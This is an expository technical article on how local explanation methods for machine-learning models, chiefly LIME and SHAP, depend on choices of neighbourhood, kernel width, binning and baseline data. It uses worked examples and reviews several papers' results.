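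Du and colleagues propose disentangled feature importance, which gives every feature its own score. The method transforms the original features into the same number of independent latent features and measures the importance of each. It then distributes each latent feature's importance among the original features according to how strongly they vary with it.

Suppose the outcome is $5x_1$ plus noise, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. They can be written in terms of two independent latent features:

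$$x_1 = 0.894z_1 + 0.447z_2 \qquad\qquad x_2 = 0.447z_1 + 0.894z_2$$

The prediction $5x_1$ is then $4.47z_1 + 2.24z_2$, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ have importances of 20 and 5. The method divides these importances between $x_1$ and $x_2$ using the squared weights, 0.8 and 0.2. Feature $x_1$ gets $0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 5 = 17$, and $x_2$ gets $0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 5 = 8$. The total is 25, the variance of the prediction. LOCO would give 9 and 0.

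Du and colleagues say that the method is for explaining where predictive information lies, not for selecting features. Here $x_2$ gets almost a third of the credit, although the outcome doesn't depend on it once $x_1$ is known. The score also describes the relationship in the population, and a fitted model is only a way to estimate it, so the score would mislead anyone auditing a particular model for its use of $x_2$.

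The result also depends on the choice of latent features. In an example from Du and colleagues, two features are identical, one latent feature equals both of them, and each original feature gets the full variance of the prediction. If the same formula is applied to a symmetric pair of latent features, as in the calculation above, each original feature gets half. Du and colleagues recommend reporting the choice of latent features and checking whether a different choice would change the conclusions.

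They applied the method to data on whether HIV-1 viruses resist the antibody VRC01, with 611 samples and 832 features in 14 groups. A group's score is the sum of its features' scores. The three highest-scoring groups describe the site where the antibody binds, sites that vary with it, and sites linked to the sugars that affect binding. An earlier analysis by Williamson and colleagues, which used a different importance measure, also found that the binding site and these sugars were central. This agreement makes it more likely that these groups matter, but it doesn't confirm how the method divides credit between them, because the leading groups are strongly correlated and another choice of latent features could divide it differently.

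## How much does a local explanation depend on what counts as nearby?

Even if a method only uses realistic inputs, a local explanation still depends on how far from the case those inputs may lie. A one-feature model shows how much this can matter. Take $f(x) = x^3 - 3x$ and explain the case $x = 0$ by fitting a straight line to the model between $-h$ and $h$, with equal weight on every point. The slope of the best line is

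$$\frac{\int_{-h}^{h} x f(x)\,dx}{\int_{-h}^{h} x^2\,dx} = \frac{3h^2}{5} - 3$$

| $h$ | Slope of the line | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −2.4 | 0.99 |
| 2.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +2.4 | 0.51 |
| 10 | +57 | 0.83 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the line reproduces.

The lines for $h = 1$ and $h = 3$ have opposite slopes, and each is the best line for its own window. The model predicts 0 at $x = 0$, −2 at $x = 1$ and 18 at $x = 3$. Someone who can raise $x$ from 0 by at most 1 needs the first line, because any such increase lowers the prediction. The second line fits poorly, but it is more useful for comparing cases across the range from −3 to 3, where high values of $x$ mostly go with high predictions.

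### The settings inside a LIME neighbourhood

In LIME, several settings together play the role of $h$:

| Setting | Usual default | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, tables | a random quartile for each feature, then a random value inside it | covers the feature's whole range |
| Sampling, images | each patch kept or replaced with equal chance | simplicity |
| Distance, tables | number of features in a different quartile from the case | follows from the binning |
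| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of features) for tables, 0.25 for images | none given |
| Number of samples | 5,000 for tables | more samples give steadier results |
| Bins | quartiles | a range such as "between 1.5 and 7.8" is easy to read |
| Image patches | Quickshift, a segmentation algorithm | patches are easier to read than pixels |

Distance is harder to define when a table mixes numbers and categories. *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter from the SLDS statistics group at LMU Munich, describes a measure that combines the two with an adjustable weight, which adds another setting. The chapter reports that LIME's creators recommend cosine distance for text, which depends on the angle between the vectors that represent two texts, and straight-line distance for images.

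The kernel width has the weakest justification, and researchers don't agree on its default. The code for tabular data, copied in Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, sets the default to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which is 2.7 for 13 features. Formulas in three papers discussed below would make it 0.75, 3.1 or 9.75. The papers also use different versions of the kernel, so a width of 1 may not mean the same thing in each.

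### How local are the defaults?

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default software for tabular data mathematically. The weight of a sample in that software is

$$\pi = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{m}{2\nu^2}\Big)$$

where $m$ is the number of features whose quartile differs from the case's and $\nu$ is the kernel width. With the width from the code, $2\nu^2$ is $1.125d$ for $d$ features. A sample that differs from the case in every feature has $m = d$, so its weight is $\exp(-1/1.125) = 0.41$. The least similar sample possible therefore counts for almost half as much as one that matches the case in every quartile, whatever the number of features.

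Weighting has very little effect on the samples. Without weights, each feature falls in the case's own quartile 25% of the time. With ten features and the default weights, this rises only to 27%.

Garreau and von Luxburg also derived what LIME computes when the width is large and all the weights are nearly equal. With $p$ bins, the coefficient of feature $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_j \text{ in the case's bin}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\Big)$$

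This equals the average prediction when the feature is in the case's bin minus the average when it is in any other bin. Both averages cover the whole range of the other features, as in a partial dependence plot. So if the effect of age on a prediction depends on blood pressure, the default explanation mostly describes the effect of age averaged over all blood pressures, even if the patient's blood pressure is extreme.

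### Why a linear model's coefficients can vanish

For a linear model, one would expect every neighbourhood to give the same answer. LIME does recover the coefficients in part. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's coefficient $\lambda_j$, and that features the model ignores get zero apart from sampling noise. But the factor of proportionality depends on the bins:

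$$\beta_j = \lambda_j \times \big(\text{mean of } x_j \text{ in the case's bin} - \text{average of its means in the other bins}\big)$$

Suppose a feature is uniform between −10 and 10 and has a coefficient of 1 in the model. For a case with a value of 1, the number of bins changes the result:

| Number of bins | Bin that contains the case | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 5 | 3.3 |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 |
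| 6 | 0 to 3.3 | 2 |

With five bins, the case is in the middle bin, whose mean is 0. The means of the other bins also average 0, so the coefficient is 0 however large $\lambda_j$ is. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this in an experiment with ten features and 5,000 samples per explanation, repeated 100 times. Changing from four bins to five moved all ten coefficients close to zero.

The bins cause other problems. With four bins, a case at 0.1 and a case at 4.9 get the same explanation, because the software uses only the bin each case falls in. A case at −0.1 gets −3.3 instead of 3.3, although it is almost identical to the case at 0.1 and the model's slope is the same for both. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps may explain some of the instability that others have observed in LIME.

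Narrower bins make the jumps smaller, but the coefficient then approaches $\lambda_j$ times the feature's distance from its mean. For a linear model with independent features, this product is the SHAP value, so its sign can mislead in the same way. To get the slope itself, one has to turn binning off.

The kernel width doesn't affect a linear model's coefficients in the default software. It did in an earlier, simplified version, which weighted samples by their actual distance from the case. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analysed that version and used it to explain the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$. With a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes have the same size. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient disappeared.

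Their formula shows how this happens. Suppose a feature follows a standard normal distribution, the case has a value of 0.5, and the model's coefficient is 1. The case's quartile runs from 0 to 0.67. LIME's coefficient is the weighted average of the feature inside this quartile minus the weighted average outside it:

| Kernel width | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|
| very large | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.13 |
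| 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.27 |

As the width shrinks, the sample weight concentrates around 0.5, which is above the middle of the quartile. Most of the weight outside the quartile is then on values above it, so the average outside the quartile is higher than the average inside it, and the coefficient becomes negative.

For non-linear models, the width can change a coefficient's sign in the default software too, as Garreau and von Luxburg showed for a kernel regression model of wine data. They recommend fairly large widths, where the coefficients are stable, and consider the default satisfactory. That is sensible for stability, but it loses most of the locality, as the weights above show.

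### Three different faults

Researchers often call LIME "unstable", which can refer to any of three faults. Two runs with the same settings can produce different explanations because they draw different random samples. Two reasonable choices of settings can also produce different explanations, however many samples each uses. Finally, the surrogate can fit the model badly even within the neighbourhood it was fitted to.

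In the cubic example with $h = 3$, suppose LIME drew random points from the window instead of using all of them. The slope would typically differ from 2.4 by about 0.3 with 100 points and by about 0.03 with 10,000. But more points would not raise $R^2$ above 0.51 or make the slope match the −2.4 found with $h = 1$. At $h = 2.24$, a very large sample would give a slope of 0 every time, and the line would explain none of the variation in the model's output.

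Taking more samples fixes only the random variation in LIME's explanations. Zhou and colleagues developed a statistical test to determine how many samples LIME needs for a steady result, but using it makes the computation take much longer. An analyst who runs LIME twice and gets the same answer has also checked only for random variation.

### Boundaries that LIME misses

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, tested whether LIME captures a classifier's nearby decision boundary, the line where the predicted class changes. They trained a random forest on 1,000 points in two interlocking half-moons and explained its predictions at three separate locations. The forest's boundary curves, so it ran in different directions near the three locations. LIME gave nearly the same direction for all three, which matched the boundary's overall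 shape better than its shape nearby.

They measured the problem with a score called local fidelity. They drew random points in a small sphere around each case and checked how well the surrogate separated the points that the model put in one class from those it put in the other. The measure was AUC, for which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The sphere's radius was 5% of the distance from the case to the farthest point in the dataset. Besides the half-moons, they used four public datasets, with a forest of 200 trees for each:

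| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The last column is for their own method, Local Surrogate. It draws points in growing spheres around the case until it finds one that the model puts in the other class. Then it samples uniformly around that point and fits the surrogate there.

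Tuning the kernel width almost solved the problem for the half-moons but did little for the real datasets, and it lowered the score on the tennis data. This is likely because LIME still drew its samples from the whole dataset. Plenty of those samples land near any case when there are only two features, but very few do when there are more, and a narrower kernel can only reweight existing samples.

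The average scores can only describe cases close to a boundary, because if a sphere contains no boundary, all its points belong to one class and AUC is undefined. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a radius can be too small to reach the boundary. Local Surrogate describes the model around the nearest boundary point, which may be some distance from the case. That suits a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what would change the decision, but it may not suit a doctor who wants to know why a patient's predicted risk is 15% and not 10%.

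### What happens when the kernel is narrow

LIME's explanations can change with the width of its kernel, and a narrower kernel should make them more local. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, tried different widths with a random forest trained on wine data, with binning turned off. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient in the explanation was zero. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. In the two cases plotted, the surrogate explained at most about 60% of the variation in the model's predictions, whatever the width.

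The zeros come from the way LIME samples first and weights afterwards. If almost no samples lie within 0.1 of the case, nearly all the weight falls on the case itself, and one point can't determine a slope. LIME's default regression also adds a ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero when the data carry little weight. For a single feature centred on its mean, the penalty multiplies the ordinary slope by

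$$\frac{S}{S + \lambda}, \qquad S = \sum_i \pi_i x_i^2$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 by default. With 5,000 samples of a feature with variance 1, each with a weight of $10^{-7}$, $S$ is 0.0005. LIME would report about one two-thousandth of the true slope.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023) say in *GLIME* that weights this small can easily occur for images. In their example, a picture has 20 patches and the width is the default 0.25. A copy with half its patches replaced gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and a copy with one replaced gets about $10^{-7}$. Only about 2 in 100,000 random copies have at most one patch replaced.

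These figures assume that the squared distance grows with the number of patches replaced. With cosine distance and the same width of 0.25, the copy with half its patches replaced would have a weight of about 0.25. The same width can therefore give an extremely narrow neighbourhood or a fairly wide one, depending on the distance measure. The diagnosis applies only to software that uses the first measure.

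Tan and colleagues tested LIME on 100 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, with the image classifier ResNet18. They explained each photograph with ten random seeds and compared the 20 most important patches between runs. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. At the default width, the index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, so two runs shared about 11 of their top 20 patches. If a picture had 40 patches, two random lists of 20 would share ten on average.

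More samples would eventually remove this variation, but the number needed could be impractical. For one photograph, two explanations with 16,384 samples each still had an index below 0.4. Removing the weights made LIME considerably more stable at small widths. Removing the ridge penalty helped only a little, which suggests that the variation comes mainly from having too few nearby samples.

Fidelity was also poor, as $R^2$ was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5 with 2,048 samples. The copies were also far from the original, and no kernel can bring them closer. If LIME blacks out half of a picture, the straight-line distance to the original is typically about 70% of the original's distance from a black picture. Tan and colleagues measured about that much on ImageNet.

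A theoretical result also suggests that LIME for images describes more than the model's behaviour close to the case being explained. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble Integrated Gradients summed over each patch. Integrated Gradients depends on the model's slope along the whole path from a baseline to the case.

### Trading stability against fit

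Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) argue in *OptiLIME* that the width of the neighbourhood involves a trade-off. In a narrow neighbourhood the model is closer to linear, so a straight line fits it better. But the points also vary less, which makes the estimated slope change more from run to run.

OptiLIME illustrates the effect of kernel width with a curve in one variable. The model to explain was a fifth-degree polynomial fitted to 20 of 100 points drawn from $x\sin(x) + 10$ between 0 and 10. As the width grew, the explanation's $R^2$ fell and an index of agreement between runs rose. OptiLIME uses this pattern to set the width automatically: the user chooses a target $R^2$, say 0.9, and the method searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. In the case the paper highlights, that width was about 0.3 in its version of the kernel.

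The finding that fit improves as the width shrinks contradicts the results of Gaudel and colleagues and of Tan and colleagues. The number of features probably explains the difference. Even a narrow window contains many samples on a curve with one variable, but it may contain none when there are dozens of features or patches.

The pattern isn't guaranteed in one dimension either. In the cubic example, $R^2$ falls to zero at $h = 2.24$ and then rises again. A search for an $R^2$ of 0.8 could stop at $h = 1.63$, with a slope of −1.4, or at $h = 6.27$, with a slope of 20.6. Only one value of $h$ gives an $R^2$ of 0.9, because $R^2$ never exceeds 0.84 for large windows.

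Visani and colleagues also applied OptiLIME to a boosted-tree model of the risk of death, trained on 79 features of 14,407 people from an American health survey. They show explanations for two people, too few to tell how well the method works in general. An extra year of age had a coefficient of 3.56 for a 65-year-old and 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The researchers interpret this as a larger effect of ageing for the older person.

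The model may well behave that way, but the two coefficients aren't enough to show it. OptiLIME set different widths for the two people to reach the same $R^2$, so the coefficients describe windows of different sizes. In the cubic example, changing only the window moves the slope for the same case from −2.4 to 2.4. A direct check would be to raise each person's age by one year, or by five, and run the model again.

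### Sampling closer to the case

Several remedies replace LIME's sampling, so that the width controls where the samples fall and every sample counts equally. S-LIME, by Gaudel and colleagues, does this by allowing partial changes. For an image, it fades patches partly towards black instead of replacing them completely. For tabular data, it adds normally distributed noise to the case. If the model is smooth, the coefficients approach the model's slopes at the case as the width approaches zero.

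Gaudel and colleagues compared it with LIME on images, time series and tables. For each method, they chose the width with the best average $R^2$ on the test cases. These are some of the results:

| Data | Model | LIME $R^2$ | S-LIME $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cifar10 images | AlexNet | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| MNIST images | VGG16 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| FordA time series | ResNet | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Compas table | neural network | 0.31 | 0.79 |
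| Compas table | logistic regression | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Compas table | random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Diabetes table | random forest | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Part of the improvement in $R^2$ may come from the smaller neighbourhoods, because a straight line fits almost any smooth curve over a short enough distance. Tests on models whose important features the researchers knew provide better evidence. For logistic regression on the Compas data, which concern criminal defendants, S-LIME identified all of those features, while LIME identified 52% on average.

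Results for the random forests improved little or not at all. A forest's prediction is constant within small regions and jumps between them, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. With a small enough width, S-LIME correctly returns these zeros, but they are useless as an explanation. Gaudel and colleagues advise a larger width for such models, which brings back the question of how large it should be. Forests and boosted trees are commonly used for tabular data, so this limitation affects many practical uses. S-LIME also can't explain text models, because a word can't be partly removed.

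The best width also varied between cases. For three time series explained with the same deep network, it was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. A width tuned on average performance could therefore be 200 times too large or too small for a particular case.

GLIME-Binomial, one of several samplers in Tan and colleagues' GLIME framework, has the same target as LIME but draws copies in proportion to their weights. In their tests, it gave stable explanations at the default width with only 200 to 400 samples. They also proved a far smaller upper bound on the number of samples it needs than on the number LIME needs. But either method may need fewer samples than its bound, and for 20 patches at the default width even the smaller bound is enormous.

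The stability result at that width also needs care. By the formula in the paper, GLIME-Binomial replaces each patch with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{1/\sigma^2}}$$

For $\sigma = 0.25$, the probability of replacing any given patch is about 1 in 9 million. In 400 copies of a picture with 40 patches, GLIME-Binomial would most likely replace none. All the copies would then be identical to the original, and the regression could not separate the patches' effects. The explanation would be perfectly stable but contain no information. If the experiment followed the formula, its stability at the default width is therefore not evidence of a better explanation. At a width of 1, the probability is 27%, so the copies do differ, and GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer samples than LIME.

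Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the picture itself. It doesn't need a replacement colour for missing patches, and its samples are close to the original. It was stable with 200 to 400 samples, and its $R^2$ was higher than LIME's. The user still has to choose the amount of noise. Tan and colleagues found that an explanation fitted with a given amount of noise usually described a somewhat larger neighbourhood best, and that the best type of noise depended on the neighbourhood's size.

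They also asked people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5, with ten participants in each of two tests. For correct predictions, GLIME scored 3.37 and LIME 2.96 on how well the explanation matched the participants' intuition. For incorrect predictions, GLIME scored 3.42 and LIME 2.33 on how much the explanation helped them understand the error. Both tests were small and measured opinion, and an explanation can match people's intuition without accurately describing the model.

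### Other surrogates and other samples

Some variants avoid random sampling or use the training data to guide it. DLIME groups the training cases by similarity and fits the surrogate to real cases near the one being explained instead of random samples, so repeated runs give identical results. But if few training cases are nearby, it has to use distant ones, and Visani and colleagues warn that the fit can then be poor. ALIME measures similarity with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the data, so its neighbourhood depends on that network's training as well as on the kernel.

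The remedies change different parts of the neighbourhood:

| Method | What it changes | What it mainly improves | Choice that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Surrogate | samples at the nearest boundary | fidelity to that boundary | radius of the sampling sphere |
| OptiLIME | sets the width from a target fit | stability for a given fit | the target $R^2$ |
| S-LIME | draws samples within the width | fidelity for smooth models | the width, and a baseline for images |
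| GLIME-Gauss | adds noise to the case | stability and fidelity on images | type and amount of noise |
| DLIME | uses real training cases | agreement between runs | which training cases count as similar |

Other researchers have adapted LIME to particular kinds of data. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) cites versions for graph neural networks, survival models and health-related time series. It also cites DSEG-LIME, which uses a different method to divide images into patches, and BMB-LIME, which allows a non-linear surrogate.

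A non-linear surrogate can reduce the dependence on the neighbourhood, but only if it has the right shape. QLIME-A adds quadratic terms, but in the cubic example a quadratic surrogate would give the same slopes at $x = 0$ as the straight line, because the model's curvature to the left of 0 is opposite to its curvature to the right. A surrogate with a cubic term would recover $x^3 - 3x$ exactly for every $h$. With many features, however, such a surrogate needs many terms and becomes hard to read. Gaudel and colleagues question whether even quadratic surrogates are interpretable in general.

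The right size of neighbourhood often depends on what the user could change, which none of these algorithms can determine. If a loan applicant can realistically raise her income by 10%, the samples should cover incomes up to 10% above her current income. The lender can then check the explanation by running the model on a few of those incomes. If the prediction rises over part of that range and falls over the rest, a single coefficient would not show this, and the lender should give her the individual predictions instead.

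## Do Shapley values avoid the choice of neighbourhood?

SHAP looks safer than LIME because it has no kernel width to tune. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) used LIME to explain a random forest trained on German credit data, and halving the kernel width changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. One SHAP algorithm also fits a weighted regression, but a fixed formula sets its weights based on how many features are present, not on distance from the case.

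SHAP's axioms determine the values only after someone has chosen how to represent missing features. SHAP fills these in from baseline cases, which can be very different from the one being explained. In practice, the choice of baseline serves much of the same purpose as the kernel width in LIME.

### A switch that gets no credit

Suppose a model has three independent features. The switch $s$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and $a$ and $c$ each have a mean of 0. The model outputs $a$ when $s = 0$ and $c$ when $s = 1$. In the case to explain, $s = 0$, $a = 1$ and $c = 1$, so the prediction is 1. The average prediction is 0.

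Shapley values need the expected prediction for every set of known features:

| Known | Expected prediction | Why |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | both possible outputs average 0 |
| $a$ | 0.5 | the output is 1 if $s = 0$ and averages 0 if $s = 1$ |
| $c$ | 0.5 | the output averages 0 if $s = 0$ and is 1 if $s = 1$ |
| $s$ | 0 | the model outputs $a$, which averages 0 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 1 | both possible outputs are 1 |
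| $a$ and $s$ | 1 | the model outputs $a$ |
| $c$ and $s$ | 0 | the model outputs $a$, which is still unknown |
| everything | 1 | the prediction for the case |

The three features can be revealed in six orders, which give these credits:

| Order | $a$ | $c$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, c, s$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $a, s, c$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $c, a, s$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $c, s, a$ | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
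| $s, a, c$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $s, c, a$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

The model doesn't use $c$ when $s = 0$, so changing $c$ would not affect this prediction, yet $c$ gets a quarter of the credit. The switch $s$, which makes the model use $a$, gets none.

Feature $c$ gets its credit from the orders in which it is added before the switch. In those orders, SHAP averages over baseline cases, including some with $s = 1$, for which the model uses $c$. The switch gets 0 because its two nonzero contributions cancel. For any case with $s = 0$, the SHAP values are $0.75a$ for $a$, $0.25c$ for $c$ and $(a - c)/4$ for the switch. If $c$ were 5 instead of 1, it would get 1.25 and outrank $a$, although the prediction would still be 1.

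Changing the baseline changes how the credit is divided. If a share $p$ of the baseline cases has $s = 1$ and everything else stays the same, then $a$ gets $1 - p/2$ and $c$ gets $p/2$:

| Share of baseline with $s = 1$ | $a$ | $c$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A baseline that contains only cases with $s = 0$ is like a narrow kernel. It gives all the credit to $a$ and can never give any to the switch. If $c$ were 5, flipping the switch would raise the prediction from 1 to 5, but an explanation with this baseline would not show this. A broad baseline gives some credit to the switch when $a$ and $c$ differ, but it also gives credit to $c$.

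### How the background data change the values

The same dependence appears in a model with no switch at all. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) explains the output of a model that adds up four features, for the case $(1, 2, 3, 4)$, with two different baselines. One is a single case of all zeros, and the other is 100 random cases with every feature uniform between 0 and 10:

| Feature value | SHAP, baseline of zeros | SHAP, 100 random cases |
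|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3.85 |
| 2 | 2 | −3.23 |
| 3 | 3 | −2.34 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.93 |

Every sign changes between the two columns. The ranking by size changes too, with the fourth feature largest in the first column and the first feature largest in the second. Both columns are correct, but they compare the prediction of 10 with different values. The first column compares it with 0, and the second with 20.36, the average prediction for the random cases.

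The second column also contains sampling noise. The features have a true mean of 5, so a very large background would give −4, −3, −2 and −1. With 100 cases, the typical error in each value is 0.29, which is the standard deviation of a feature divided by the square root of 100. Reducing it to 0.03 would take about 10,000 cases.

*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) examined this noise for one deep-learning model and one dataset. As the background grew, both the SHAP values for individual cases and the overall feature rankings became more stable. The paper recommends using the largest background that computing resources allow, possibly the whole training set.

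That is sensible advice for reducing noise, but it doesn't determine which population to compare with, just as extra samples in LIME don't determine the kernel width.

### Piecewise linear models

Amoukou and Brunel prove that the problem in the switch example affects models that divide the inputs into rectangular regions and use a different linear formula in each, when the features are independent. They show that a feature's SHAP value in these models is a sum of terms from all the regions, including those that don't contain the case. A feature can therefore get credit even if its coefficient is zero in the case's region and it isn't used to set the boundaries.

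Their abstract says such features have no influence on the model's output, which is too strong. If a feature has a coefficient of zero in every region and doesn't define any boundary, their formula gives it exactly zero. The theorem is about features that the model uses in other regions, such as $c$, which it uses when $s = 1$. Amoukou and Brunel also apply the result to neural networks built from rectified linear units, which are piecewise linear. The regions of these networks usually have slanted sides, so the proof doesn't cover them directly, although averaging over distant regions would cause the same kind of problem.

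As an alternative, they propose R-LOCO, a regional version of the leave-one-covariate-out method described earlier. It has three steps:

1. For every case and every feature, measure how much worse the prediction gets without that feature.
2. Group together the cases that have similar results across all features.
3. Explain each case with the average results for its group.

In the switch example, suppose that $a$ and $c$ are each −1 or 1 with equal chance, and that one group contains exactly the cases with $s = 0$. With squared error, R-LOCO gives scores of 1 for $a$, 0 for $c$ and 0.5 for $s$, which fixes both faults. Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a group lies entirely within one region, its scores depend only on that region's formula. Strictly, this holds only for features that don't set the boundaries, since the score for $s$ here depends on $c$ as well as $a$. If some cases are in the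 wrong group, the resulting error in the scores is proportional to their share.

They tested the method on three simulated models with known switches. The first has six features, each uniform between −1 and 1, and outputs $x_1 + x_2$ if $x_6 \le 0$ and $x_3 + x_4$ otherwise. The second adds squares and square roots, and the third uses products of features. For each case, they counted how many of the features in use appeared among the method's top-ranked features, leaving out the switches. These are the averages over 50 runs:

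| Method | Linear | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| LOCO, same scores for every case | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

The 41% reported for SHAP is hard to reconcile with the paper's theorem. In the linear model, when $x_6 \le 0$, the theorem gives SHAP values of $0.75x_1$, $0.75x_2$, $0.25x_3$ and $0.25x_4$. The coefficients on the two features in use, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are three times as large as those on $x_3$ and $x_4$, so exact SHAP values should pick out the features in use about 80% of the time. Choosing two of the five features at random would score 40%. The reported figure may therefore come from how the experiment computed or scored the values, and R-LOCO's advantage on this model is probably much smaller than reported.

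Some of SHAP's remaining errors are also debatable. SHAP ranks $x_3$ above $x_1$ only when $x_1$ is less than a third as far from zero as $x_3$. If $x_1$ is 0.01, for example, the model uses it, but $x_1$ adds almost nothing to the prediction. R-LOCO avoids these errors because it gives $x_1$ the same score for every case in the group, whatever the value of $x_1$.

Amoukou and Brunel also trained boosted-tree models on two real datasets, set the highest-ranked features to zero and measured how much accuracy fell. On diabetes data, setting R-LOCO's top features to zero reduced accuracy more than doing the same with any other method's. On California housing data, this was true only for the top three features, and another regional method did slightly better after that. The test suits R-LOCO because both measure a loss of accuracy, whereas SHAP measures changes in the prediction. Setting a feature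 to zero can also create unrealistic inputs.

R-LOCO still requires a choice of neighbourhood, because someone has to choose how to group the cases. When Amoukou and Brunel grouped cases by their feature values instead, the score on the linear model fell from 97% to 89%. The method can also merge groups that behave differently. If the model outputs $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when it is negative, removing either feature has the same effect on the squared error in both regions, so the method can't separate them. The importance scores would still be right, but they wouldn't show that $x_2$ has opposite effects in the two regions. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding signed errors to the grouping step to separate such cases.

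### Can an irrelevant feature outrank a relevant one?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to SHAP on logical grounds. In their argument, a set of features guarantees a prediction if holding those features at their current values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the others take. Such a set is irreducible if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible set, and irrelevant otherwise.

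They illustrate the definition with a Boolean version of the switch, which outputs $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ when $x_1 = 0$. For the case $(1, 0, 1)$, the output is 0 and the only irreducible set is $x_1$ and $x_2$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. For $(1, 1, 1)$, the output is 1 and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are again an irreducible set. There is also a second one, $x_2$ and $x_3$, because if both are 1, the output is 1 whichever way the switch is set. Feature $x_3$ is therefore relevant in the second case, although the model doesn't use it in either case.

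Their follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), constructs functions where an irrelevant feature gets the largest SHAP value. One has four features and outputs 1 if $x_4 = 1$ and exactly two of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1, and 0 otherwise. At $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ the output is 0 because the first three features are all 1. It would still be 0 if $x_4$ changed, so $x_4$ is irrelevant. The only irreducible set is $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$.

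With all 16 possible inputs as the baseline, the average output is 3/16. The SHAP values are −0.12 for each of the first three features and +0.17 for $x_4$, so the irrelevant feature ranks first. $x_4$ gets a positive value because the output can be 1 only if $x_4$ is 1. Revealing $x_4 = 1$ first, for example, doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8.

To see how common this is, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 Boolean functions of four variables that aren't constant. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the function's 16 inputs, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one input. Going by the paper's counts, across all inputs to all these functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at most 10% and ranks first for 0.16%. The functions aren't a sample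 of trained models, so none of these figures shows how often the problem occurs in practice.

### Different questions, different zeros

A defender of SHAP can reply that Shapley values divide up the difference between a prediction and the baseline average, and are not meant to test logical relevance. In the four-feature example, that difference is $0 - 3/16$. An input with $x_4 = 1$ is more likely than a random input to give an output of 1, and a positive value for $x_4$ correctly reflects this.

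The reply does answer the charge that SHAP breaks its own axioms. The relevant axiom gives a feature zero if revealing it never changes the expected prediction, whatever the order in which features are revealed. Revealing $x_4$ does change the expected prediction, so the axiom doesn't apply to it.

The reply doesn't justify some of the claims made for Shapley values. Marques-Silva and Huang quote a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature's contributions will reflect any effect it might have on the output. The switch example contradicts this, because $s$ raises the expected prediction in one order and lowers it in another, yet gets a Shapley value of zero. The reply also doesn't help someone who uses the ranking to decide what to check. If an engineer wanted to know why the four-feature function returned 0, SHAP would rank $x_4$ first, even though it is the one input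 that could have been wrong without affecting the result.

A different baseline would fix the attribution in this example. If every baseline case had $x_4 = 1$, the SHAP value of $x_4$ would be 0 and the other three would get −0.125 each. But to choose that baseline, the engineer would already have to know that $x_4$ could be left out of the comparison.

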